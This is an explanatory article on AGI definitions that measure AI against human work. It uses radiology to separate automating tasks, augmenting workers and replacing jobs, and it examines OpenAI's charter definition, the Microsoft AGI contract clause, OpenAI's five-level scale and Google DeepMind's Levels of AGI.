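# AGI definitions and roadmaps that measure AI against human work

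## Tasks, jobs and the difference between helping and replacing workers

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) describe their goal by comparing future systems with human workers. Whether a stated goal of building AI that beats people at their work is also a goal of replacing them depends partly on what the company means and partly on how employers, customers and regulators respond to what it builds.

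The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell chatbots, which answer a user's messages, and also AI agents. An agent takes a goal, such as repairing a fault in a piece of software, and works toward it over many steps, using tools like a web browser and checking its results along the way. Many of the developers' stated goals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI about as capable as people, or more so, across most kinds of work or thought. The main ones are:

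- OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- OpenAI's reported scale of five levels starts with chatbots and ends with AI that does the work of an organization.
- Some people in the field speak of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could take on much as it takes on an employee who works from home.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his summary of what he calls powerful AI.
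- Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI, as Fletcher and Khan (2026) report in *Pathways to AGI*.
- Google DeepMind, which Fletcher and Khan also quote, describes AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

A work-based target is a goal that measures AI against the paid work people do. None of the phrases above mentions replacing anyone, and whether they imply it depends on a few distinctions. Radiology, the medical specialty that reads X-rays and other scans, illustrates them well because people have been predicting the end of that job for ten years. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", expecting AI to do the work better within five to ten years. He has since said that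 he spoke too broadly, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. In 2025 American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. They were still in demand in November 2026, according to O'Donnell and Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

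### A job is a bundle of tasks

A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one person to carry. A hospital radiologist's job, for example, includes the task of reading chest X-rays. The US Labor Department's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, also lists conferring with other doctors about diagnoses, reviewing requests for procedures and coordinating radiology services with the rest of the hospital. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. That figure may not hold across the profession. One reader of her article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

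A task that AI can take over may be only a small part of a job. In Norway's breast screening program, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated how much time AI would save by taking over one of the two readings. Some 247,000 examinations a year, at two minutes of radiologists' time each, take 6.5 person-years, so AI would save about 3.3. But the country's 16 breast centers had 70.7 radiologist positions, and reading screening mammograms took up only 9% of that working time, so giving half of the reading to AI would free 4.5% of it.

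Even that saving is fragile. If the AI led doctors to call back 5.5% of women for further examination instead of 3.2%, the extra appointments would take about 4.6 person-years, more than the machine had saved. (Trials so far suggest no change in callbacks or a modest rise.)

### Automation, augmentation and replacement

Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do. Economists describe it as moving tasks from workers to capital, the equipment and software that a firm owns. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) uses the term in this sense. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person who still does the work more productive or more able. Replacement is a stronger claim, that a machine takes over a person's whole job and not only some of its tasks.

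One product can both automate and augment work. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, software automated some mammogram readings by assigning one radiologist instead of two, and augmented the remaining readings by helping radiologists detect cancers. A radiologist remained accountable throughout. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with the usual two readers, and raised no more false alarms. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*.

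Whether a tool augments workers depends on its results, so a developer cannot guarantee augmentation by designing the tool to assist. Beger and colleagues cite an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some performed meaningfully worse with AI than without it. Neither experience nor specialty predicted which radiologists would do worse.

Employers can cut jobs even when AI only augments workers. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) describe how this happened at the Chinese health-check company iKang in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*. iKang used to keep two or three radiologists at each of its more than 150 branches, then introduced AI that reads every scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist still reads the full scan and makes the final judgment, but in about half the time, by the company's estimate. Because each radiologist could now read more scans, iKang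 moved most of the reading to 16 regional centers and cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while reading as many images as before.

At iKang, 240 posts were lost even though the software did not take over any radiologist's whole job. It clearly helped the radiologists who stayed, who were mostly the more experienced ones and now earn more. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) makes the general point that AI can complement individual junior workers while reducing firms' demand for them. So even if a developer keeps its promise to build tools that help workers, employers may still need fewer workers.

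### Substitutes and complements

Economists have a separate pair of terms for the effect on demand. A technology is a substitute for human labor if it lowers the demand for that labor as it gets cheaper, and a complement if it raises it. Some simple arithmetic shows why the same tool can be either. If patients need $Q$ scans a year and each radiologist can read $r$ of them, then the work takes

$$N = \frac{Q}{r}$$

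radiologists. AI that doubles $r$ halves $N$ if $Q$ stays put. That is roughly what happened at iKang, where the volume of images held steady: halving the reading time would take 400 radiologists down to about 200, and pooling the work in regional centers presumably accounts for the other 40. But if faster and cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans, $Q$ grows as well, and once it grows by a larger factor than $r$ the hospital needs more radiologists than it had before.

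Something like this happened when hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study of Vancouver General Hospital, whose radiologists became 27% more productive at plain X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans within a year of the switch. At American hospitals that digitized, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more imaging, and the amount per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. By Mousa's account, no radiologists lost their jobs over the change.

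The evidence that AI has complemented radiologists in the same way is weaker than it looks. Gong and colleagues note that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by 55% in the decade after Hinton's remark. Experts interviewed by CNN attributed the demand for radiology to an aging population and doctors' greater use of imaging in diagnosis, so staff numbers might have grown as fast or faster without AI. The Mayo figure does show that software can be good at reading scans without quickly replacing a radiology department's staff.

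The mix of tasks in a job also matters. iKang's radiologists did little but read scans and note anything abnormal, and a general physician combined their notes with the patient's other results. A tool that halves reading time would halve the time spent on most of that job. For the hospital radiologists in the 2012 study, it would free less than a fifth of the week. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a related idea. They argue that labor markets price jobs rather than tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. When separation is easy (a weak bundle), AI takes over the task and the job narrows. When it is hard (a strong bundle), AI improves the work and the human stays.

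Demand for workers also affects pay, which need not move with the number of jobs. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of the tasks of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%, and that employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, this is because removing the simple parts of a job leaves work that fewer people are qualified to do, while removing the specialized parts lets more people in.

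### Capability, deployment and autonomy

All of this concerns what people use AI for (deployment), which differs from what AI is able to do (capability). In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. Yet one 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

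Mousa gives several reasons for the gap. A tool's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Regulators ask for much stronger evidence to let software work without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. Better models would remove only some of these obstacles. People in medicine disagree about how much each one matters. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him but argues that the technology is not ready.

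A hospital may also have good reason to keep a person whom the machine outperforms. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Smithsonian magazine a hypothetical case in which AI finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists find 90%. Because people and machines make different mistakes, the radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the software misses, so the two together can beat the AI alone. This works only if the radiologist can tell when to overrule the software. In a study mentioned in the same article, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions. The case for keeping the human therefore depends on evidence, and it could weaken as the software improves.

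Ben West (2025) objects in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that the law forbids patients to use AI in place of a human radiologist, so we can learn little from the job's survival about occupations without such protection. Radiology is enough to show that outperforming people at a task does not by itself replace them, but we cannot infer from it how long a less protected job would last. Content moderation, by contrast, requires no license, and machines make 94% of the moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Mousa's figures.

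Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out work without a person directing or checking each step. Software that marks suspicious shadows for a radiologist has little autonomy. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, has a good deal, since no physician needs to read the image, but it works this way only for adults not already diagnosed with this eye disease and only when the photograph is clear enough. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. Radiologists still read the other mammograms, and clearance to use the system does not mean that clinics are using it yet.

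More autonomy makes replacement easier, but it does not determine how many people will have the job. Beger, Korchi and Agten, two radiologists and an executive at the equipment maker GE HealthCare, each described the radiologist's job in 2035. All three expected AI to handle routine scans with far more autonomy than it has today. Korchi predicted that the profession would grow along with the demand for imaging. Beger predicted that it would shrink because each radiologist would get through more work. Agten also expected it to shrink, and to split into a few well-paid specialists and a large remote workforce checking the AI's reports for much lower pay.

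## OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. People frequently quote this definition and often get a word wrong, which usually changes the meaning.

One of the charter's promises also depends on the phrase. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful, safety-minded project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter offers "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Anyone holding OpenAI to this promise would have to distinguish AGI from something that falls just short of it, but the charter gives no test for doing so, and no judge, list of occupations, price or year.

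### The definition phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes a program that only gives advice, but it leaves the required degree of autonomy undefined. An AI that does a month of bookkeeping by itself while a person approves each payment may or may not qualify. It is also unclear whether the AI must choose its own goals, though presumably it need not, since human employees mostly don't. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, a researcher at OpenAI, who expects people to delegate more complex work to the company's GPT-6 Astra model, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". How high that level must be for the system to count as highly autonomous is a judgment call.

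OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", so no single model has to do everything. A thousand specialized programs, such as one for tax returns and another for routing trucks, would seem to qualify together. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, quotes the definition in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans", and reads it as describing AI that can replace workers one for one. That reading fits the singular better than OpenAI's plural.

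The definition also leaves open what counts as part of a system. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar situations, using the test's standard harness (the software and tools around the model), and 99.9% using an enhanced one.

OpenAI's definition requires AI to "outperform" humans, while Google DeepMind's requires only that it match them. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has written that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks, as Fletcher and Khan report. But OpenAI's charter does not specify which humans the AI must outperform. The median accountant, the best accountant and an adult with no training in accounting are very different standards. The charter also does not specify what the AI must be better at. A machine may be faster than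 a person but make more mistakes, or be better on average but much worse in the worst case, and the charter gives no way to weigh one against the other.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but of what? Imagine an economy of 100 workers. Thirty of them do office work and earn $100,000 each, and seventy do physical work and earn $40,000 each. Now let AI outdo every office worker and none of the others. If we count workers, AI has covered 30% of the work. If we count wages, it has covered

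$$\frac{30 \times 100{,}000}{30 \times 100{,}000 + 70 \times 40{,}000} \approx 52\%,$$

and AGI has arrived. If the physical workers then get a raise to $45,000, the share drops to 49% and AGI has gone away again, although nobody has touched the software. Counting tasks gives yet another answer. An AI that beats people at 60% of the tasks in every job outperforms them at most work, and still cannot do any job from end to end.

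According to Forlini's article, OpenAI defines AGI as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work. That wording would remove the counting problem and make the definition far harder to meet.

"Economically valuable work" is a less firm part of the definition than it sounds, because wages and prices are public facts but specific to a particular society. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and "what societies choose to reward". The raise in the imaginary economy is a small example of this.

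### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of measuring AI against jobs is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, suggested an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. To pass Nilsson's test, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted by the Foresight Institute. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

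Nilsson also claimed that human-level AI would mean machines could automate most of the tasks people do for pay, which is very close to the charter's wording. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues note the parallel in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The charter cites no predecessors, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Nilsson's version is mostly clearer where the two differ. He requires machines only to do the jobs, while OpenAI requires them to do the work better than people. He counts jobs, so a program cannot pass by doing only the easy parts of each. His list also includes cleaning hotel rooms, so AGI would need a body to meet his definition. The charter leaves that question open, which matters a great deal because so much paid work is physical. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that including or excluding bodies is a judgment about which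 tasks are valuable.

Nilsson's test also produces a score that can rise slowly for decades, while OpenAI's definition sets a threshold, which encourages people to announce that they have crossed it.

### Hard cases

OpenAI's charter doesn't say whether an AI must also cost less than a human to "outperform" one. An AI that drafts better contracts than a lawyer outperforms the lawyer in the plain sense of the word, but if each contract takes $2,000 of computing and the lawyer charges $1,000, most clients would still hire the lawyer. Surveys of AI researchers include cost by asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) groups the charter with definitions that require a lower price, while acknowledging that the charter leaves cost open.

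Whether AI replaces workers can depend on its price as well as its ability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports an economist's argument that most jobs would survive because automating them would not be worthwhile. If that is right, OpenAI could meet its definition of AGI while most people kept their jobs. Conversely, a machine that does slightly worse work than people for a hundredth of the price could replace everyone in an office without bringing AGI any closer.

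Unpaid care raises a different problem for the definition. A parent looks after a toddler without pay, while a nursery worker does much the same work for a wage. If economic value means pay, an AI that outperforms the nursery worker counts toward AGI, but the same AI doing the parent's work at home does not. A statistician could instead value the parent's hours at what a nursery would charge. Care would then make up a large part of all economically valuable work, and an AI that outperformed humans at all office work might still not outperform them at "most" of the total.

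*Unsocial Intelligence* objects that the definition assumes other kinds of work are less valuable, and Johnson makes a similar complaint about care, responsibility and ethical judgment. These objections seem fair against anyone who treats the charter as an account of what matters in general. They have less force against someone who only wants to measure AI's effect on the economy, since a measure can leave something out without implying that it is less valuable.

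The law reserves some jobs for people. A judge's ruling, for example, is binding because a judge made it. An AI might write better-reasoned judgments than any judge and still have no power to sentence anyone. If the work of judging includes that authority, AI cannot do it however capable it becomes, and a legislature could postpone AGI by passing a statute. If the work is only the reasoning, AI could outperform every judge without replacing any of them. The second reading seems more natural, since the charter compares performance and does not mention adoption, but it is hard to verify. Aguilera Briones points out that a standard based on what is feasible is difficult to settle without deployment. Nobody can fully show that an AI would be a better judge than a person until it has decided cases.

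The case that bears most on replacement is the person who, working with AI, beats the AI alone. In Curtis Langlotz's lung-scan example, where software finds 95% of nodules and radiologists 90%, the share that both miss would be, if their mistakes were independent of each other,

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005,$$

so together they could find up to 99.5%. (This best case ignores false alarms and wrong deference to the software.) The software has outperformed the radiologist, and a hospital that cares about finding nodules still wants both.

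The charter's phrase "outperform humans" could mean outperforming humans working alone or humans using the best tools available, including AI. If it means humans alone, AGI could arrive while nearly everyone is still worth employing for the quality of their work. If it means humans with AI, AGI arrives only when adding a person no longer improves the result, and by then employers have lost one of their main reasons for keeping people.

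### Which year's work counts

About 90% of Americans lived on farms in 1776, by a common rough estimate. They plowed, reaped, threshed and spun by hand or with animals, and machines now do nearly all of that better than any person could. Much of the work was unpaid, because families ate what they grew or because enslaved people did it, but it still had economic value. Machines have therefore long outperformed humans at most of the economically valuable work of 1776. Americans still have jobs, many of which nobody then could have imagined.

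OpenAI's definition needs to specify which year's work it means, but it does not. A fleet of self-driving farm machines, with some automatic looms and mills, would be highly autonomous and would outperform people at most of the work of 1776, yet hardly anyone would call it artificial general intelligence. The definition's autonomy requirement excludes tractors and combine harvesters that need drivers, but it would not exclude this fleet.

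The two natural choices are the year of the charter and the year in which somebody claims to have built AGI. Write $W_t$ for the economically valuable work that people do in year $t$, and $A_s$ for everything that the machines of year $s$ do better than people. With a fixed baseline, AGI exists in year $s$ once

$$\frac{|W_{2018} \cap A_s|}{|W_{2018}|} > \frac{1}{2},$$

where the bars stand for whichever measure of quantity we have chosen, such as hours or wages. With a moving baseline, $W_s$ takes the place of $W_{2018}$. As machines improve, the fixed share can only go up. The moving share can go down, because people leave the work that machines do well and take up work that machines do badly.

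The choice of baseline makes a large difference to what AGI would mean for workers. Under the fixed baseline, AGI might arrive when most people have already moved to other work, as the farmers' descendants did. Under the moving baseline, AI would have to beat people at most of the work they do at the time, including those new jobs. In that case, the history of farm automation is only limited reassurance, because threshing machines could not do the factory jobs that farmhands moved to, whereas a sufficiently general AI might also learn workers' next jobs.

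Other definitions name a year. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold, common in forecasting and AI risk research, that requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. The percentage is debatable, but naming the year means that everyone who applies the threshold considers the same jobs.

### What critics and defenders say

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues remark that the charter's definition does not explicitly emphasize generality. For example, a thousand specialized programs could together cover most paid work yet be unable to take on any occupation their builders had not planned for. Nilsson saw this problem and urged researchers to build general systems that could learn any job, but his test as stated does not require such systems.

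How much the definition's lack of a generality requirement matters depends on what the definition is used for. Doing most paid work requires some kind of breadth, whether in one system or across many, and losing a job to a narrow program is no better for the worker than losing it to a general one. The critics' own account also suggests that adding the word "general" would not have helped much. They distinguish eight notions of generality in machine learning, such as variety of tasks and success with unfamiliar data, and complain that most papers never define the term.

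They also object to economic value as a research goal. They describe a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit, and they give OpenAI's definition as an example. This objection is to the goal itself, so it would stand even if OpenAI made the wording perfectly precise.

Aguilera Briones rates definitions of AGI on whether they are precise enough to settle a public dispute. The five criteria are whether a definition yields a test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom or what to compare the AI with, and stays stable over time. The charter's definition scores "partial" on all five. It names human workers as the comparison but does not specify the occupations, the quality of the work, the supervision, the cost or the time.

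The paper is a little unfair on autonomy. It calls the charter's position unstated, although the definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". The charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be, which someone ruling on a claim would need to know. The ratings are also one author's judgments, and independent raters have yet to test them. Still, they place the charter above definitions that only require AI to beat people at cognitive tasks, which get a low mark on four of the five criteria, and below one that applies psychological tests and compares AI with a well-educated adult, which gets a high mark on three.

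Aguilera Briones also gives the best case for the charter. However AGI is defined, it matters because of its effect on work, so a definition based on work measures something society cares about. People also already record what work pays, how long it takes and whether the customer sent it back. One can give a professional and an AI the same assignment and have experts compare the results, as OpenAI later did in its GDPval test. OpenAI has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, and smarter at what. The charter leaves her first question open but partly answers the second by specifying economically valuable work.

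The phrase in OpenAI's charter is a reasonable start for a forecast about labor but an odd way to define intelligence, because economic value is not a mental ability. An AI can displace a worker because it is cheap, and it can match human thought in areas where nobody pays for thinking.

Even as a forecast, OpenAI's definition needs more exact wording. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while full automation of labor did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. These dates are several years old and may be outdated, but the 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions shows how much forecasts depend on phrasing.

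### A contract that depended on the word

The definition's vagueness mattered little while it only described a mission, but it mattered a great deal once OpenAI put AGI into a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' own announcements. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed.

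*AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's board had the power to declare that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to benefit from a decision its own board would make, since the declaration would return control of its technology. Microsoft had the opposite interest, and the charter's eleven-word definition of AGI could not have settled a dispute between them.

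The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rightly call this a stark departure from the public definition. Profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what the AI can do. A popular chatbot with little competition might earn $100 billion without outperforming many workers, while an AI that outperformed nearly everyone might earn much less if rivals sold something equally good.

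The profit threshold is less exact than it looks. The reported test is whether systems have the *ability* to generate the profits, so the parties could still have argued about whether profits not yet earned counted. Fletcher and Khan ask how AGI would "generate" profit, and whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value.

Microsoft pressed to have the clause removed. In August 2025, during the dispute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was "not a super-useful term". In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not include criteria for the panel. In a joint statement in February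 2026, the companies confirmed that the contract had its own definition of AGI and that the definition had not changed.

Two months later, on April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the license would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. The announcement uses calendar dates and does not mention AGI, although both companies had billions of dollars at stake and strong reason to define the term. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract.

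The day before that announcement, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated what OpenAI stands for. He keeps the charter's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but drops its definition of AGI and does not give another. He writes instead of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

The charter's commitments cover broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Altman's five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The principles don't include a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects to need, at times, to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

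Altman's newer post is more reassuring about work than the charter. It describes people as users who will "accomplish increasingly valuable tasks" with OpenAI's services, which frames AI as augmenting human work. But Altman also writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part in creating value, which would hardly be necessary if AI left the labor market unchanged. The post does not mention the charter, and it neither restates nor withdraws the charter's definition of AGI.

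### The "AGI era" of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Forlini reports that he had once expected AGI to come in a single big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

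A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to The New Stack's account, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), the answer was that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, and Brockman instead described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, the same statement from OpenAI's board could have started a process that ended some of Microsoft's rights.

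Altman had sounded more dismissive of the term. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, which Sources scheduled for September 1. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance. The two men disagreed more about whether the label was worth using than about the technology.

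They also used different definitions. Franzen compared the announcement with the charter's wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman offered another test, invention, at a preview for customers, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters" and called this "a very AGI-like thing". Invention is a small part of paid work, and a machine could be very good at it without being able to do other jobs, such as running a hotel.

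Brockman's argument rested largely on Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does. OpenAI showed it formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court, and said it could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement. People earn a living doing several of these tasks, so the evidence is relevant to the charter's definition, but it covers only work done at a screen and leaves out most of what cleaners and roofers do. To show that Astra meets the definition, OpenAI would have to say what share of all economically valuable work such tasks make up and which workers Astra outperforms at them.

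Critics did not hold OpenAI to the charter's definition either. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but few employers pay for what an eight-year-old can do, so an AI could fail at all of it and still meet the charter's definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, called Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its test measures how well a system copes with new problems rather than how well it does paid work.

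### What the definition entails

If OpenAI or anyone else built exactly what the charter describes, machines could do more than half of valuable work, by some measure, better than people can and without close direction. The charter's wording alone implies that people would not be needed to do that work well, and that it could be automated if price and law allowed.

The charter's definition also excludes AI that only augments human workers. A system that made every worker ten times as productive, but could do nothing unless a person steered it, might do more good than any autonomous system. It still would not count as AGI, because it would work through people rather than outperform them.

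OpenAI's definition does not require that anyone use AI in place of people. *Keep the Future Human* describes AGI as "specifically what can fully replace thought workers". The "can" is roughly right for much of that work, if we count whole jobs and not scattered tasks. The gap between being able to replace workers and actually replacing them depends on how the definition is read. If AI only has to beat unaided people at the work of some past year, AGI is compatible with nearly everyone having a job. If it has to beat people who use AI themselves, at the work they are doing now, then for most work an employer would need a reason other than the quality of the result to keep a person on, such as a lower price, a legal requirement or a customer who prefers a human being.

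## Staged levels from chatbots to whole organizations

OpenAI's charter sets a single threshold for AGI and describes no stages on the way to it. In July 2024 the company's leaders showed their staff a scale with five levels for tracking progress. The scale became public when Bloomberg reproduced an internal document, whose wording Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
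2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at the first level and on the verge of the second. Only the reasoner level came with anything like a standard. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a reasoner as a system that does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. The published wording for the other levels doesn't specify how well the AI must perform or who would judge it.

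The scale doesn't mention AGI either. Goldman asks whether AGI arrives with organizations, with innovators or at some unlisted sixth level. The charter's definition doesn't exactly match any of these levels. An AI that did everything a small software company does would reach the top of the scale but might still be worse than people at nursing, construction and most other paid work.

### What changes at the last level

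On OpenAI's scale, skill and independence rise together. A reasoner is a more skilled chatbot, and an agent (level 3) differs from a reasoner mainly because it acts on its conclusions. An innovator (level 4) is more skilled still, and an AI that does an organization's work has more skill and independence than any level below it. A single number is a poor fit for a system that helps scientists invent drugs but only answers their questions, because it has the skill of level 4 without the independence of level 3. IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, is the opposite case because it works without a physician but cannot hold a conversation.

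The order of the levels is partly a guess. A grocery chain can run for decades without inventing anything, so AI might be able to run one before it can help invent something.

The first four levels describe things that one worker might do in a day: talk, solve a problem, act on the answer, and help to invent something. OpenAI describes innovators, the fourth level, as aiding invention, which suggests that a human inventor is still involved. An organization's work includes the tasks of all its staff and the work that connects them, such as hiring, setting budgets and deciding what to make. Radiologists have kept their jobs partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks. An AI that did the work of a whole radiology practice would do all of those tasks and the practice manager's too, so the practice would need owners but no employees.

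The organization level still describes a capability, and a firm could buy such a system and keep its staff. But AI at this level could replace workers in a way that AI at the earlier levels mostly could not. Software replaces a radiologist only if a hospital decides to use it that way. A firm run by AI could take customers from existing firms, whose workers would lose their jobs even if their employers never chose to automate. This would require customers willing to buy from such a firm and laws that let it trade.

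The published definition of the organization level is one short phrase, so it is unclear how much an AI must do to reach it. A bookkeeper who works alone also runs a business. If doing that bookkeeper's work is enough, the organization level is barely a step above agents.

### Google DeepMind's two scales

Eight researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed a different scheme in November 2023. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates how well a system performs separately from how independently people let it work. It also distinguishes narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general systems, which do a wide range of mental tasks and can learn new ones.

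"Levels of AGI" defines five levels of performance above level 0, which is no AI. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and an "exceptional" one (originally called "virtuoso") reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most mental tasks.

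The autonomy scale describes what is left for the person to do. The last column of the table gives the performance at which each arrangement is likely to work, according to the paper.

| Autonomy level | What the person does | Performance likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Everything | None |
| 1. Tool | Controls the task and hands over routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | Calls on the AI for a substantial contribution | Expert narrow AI or emerging general AI |
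| 3. Collaborator | Shares goals and tasks with the AI as an equal | Expert narrow AI or competent general AI |
| 4. Expert | Guides an AI that leads, or does some subtasks | Expert general AI |
| 5. Agent | Nothing, because the AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional or superhuman general AI |

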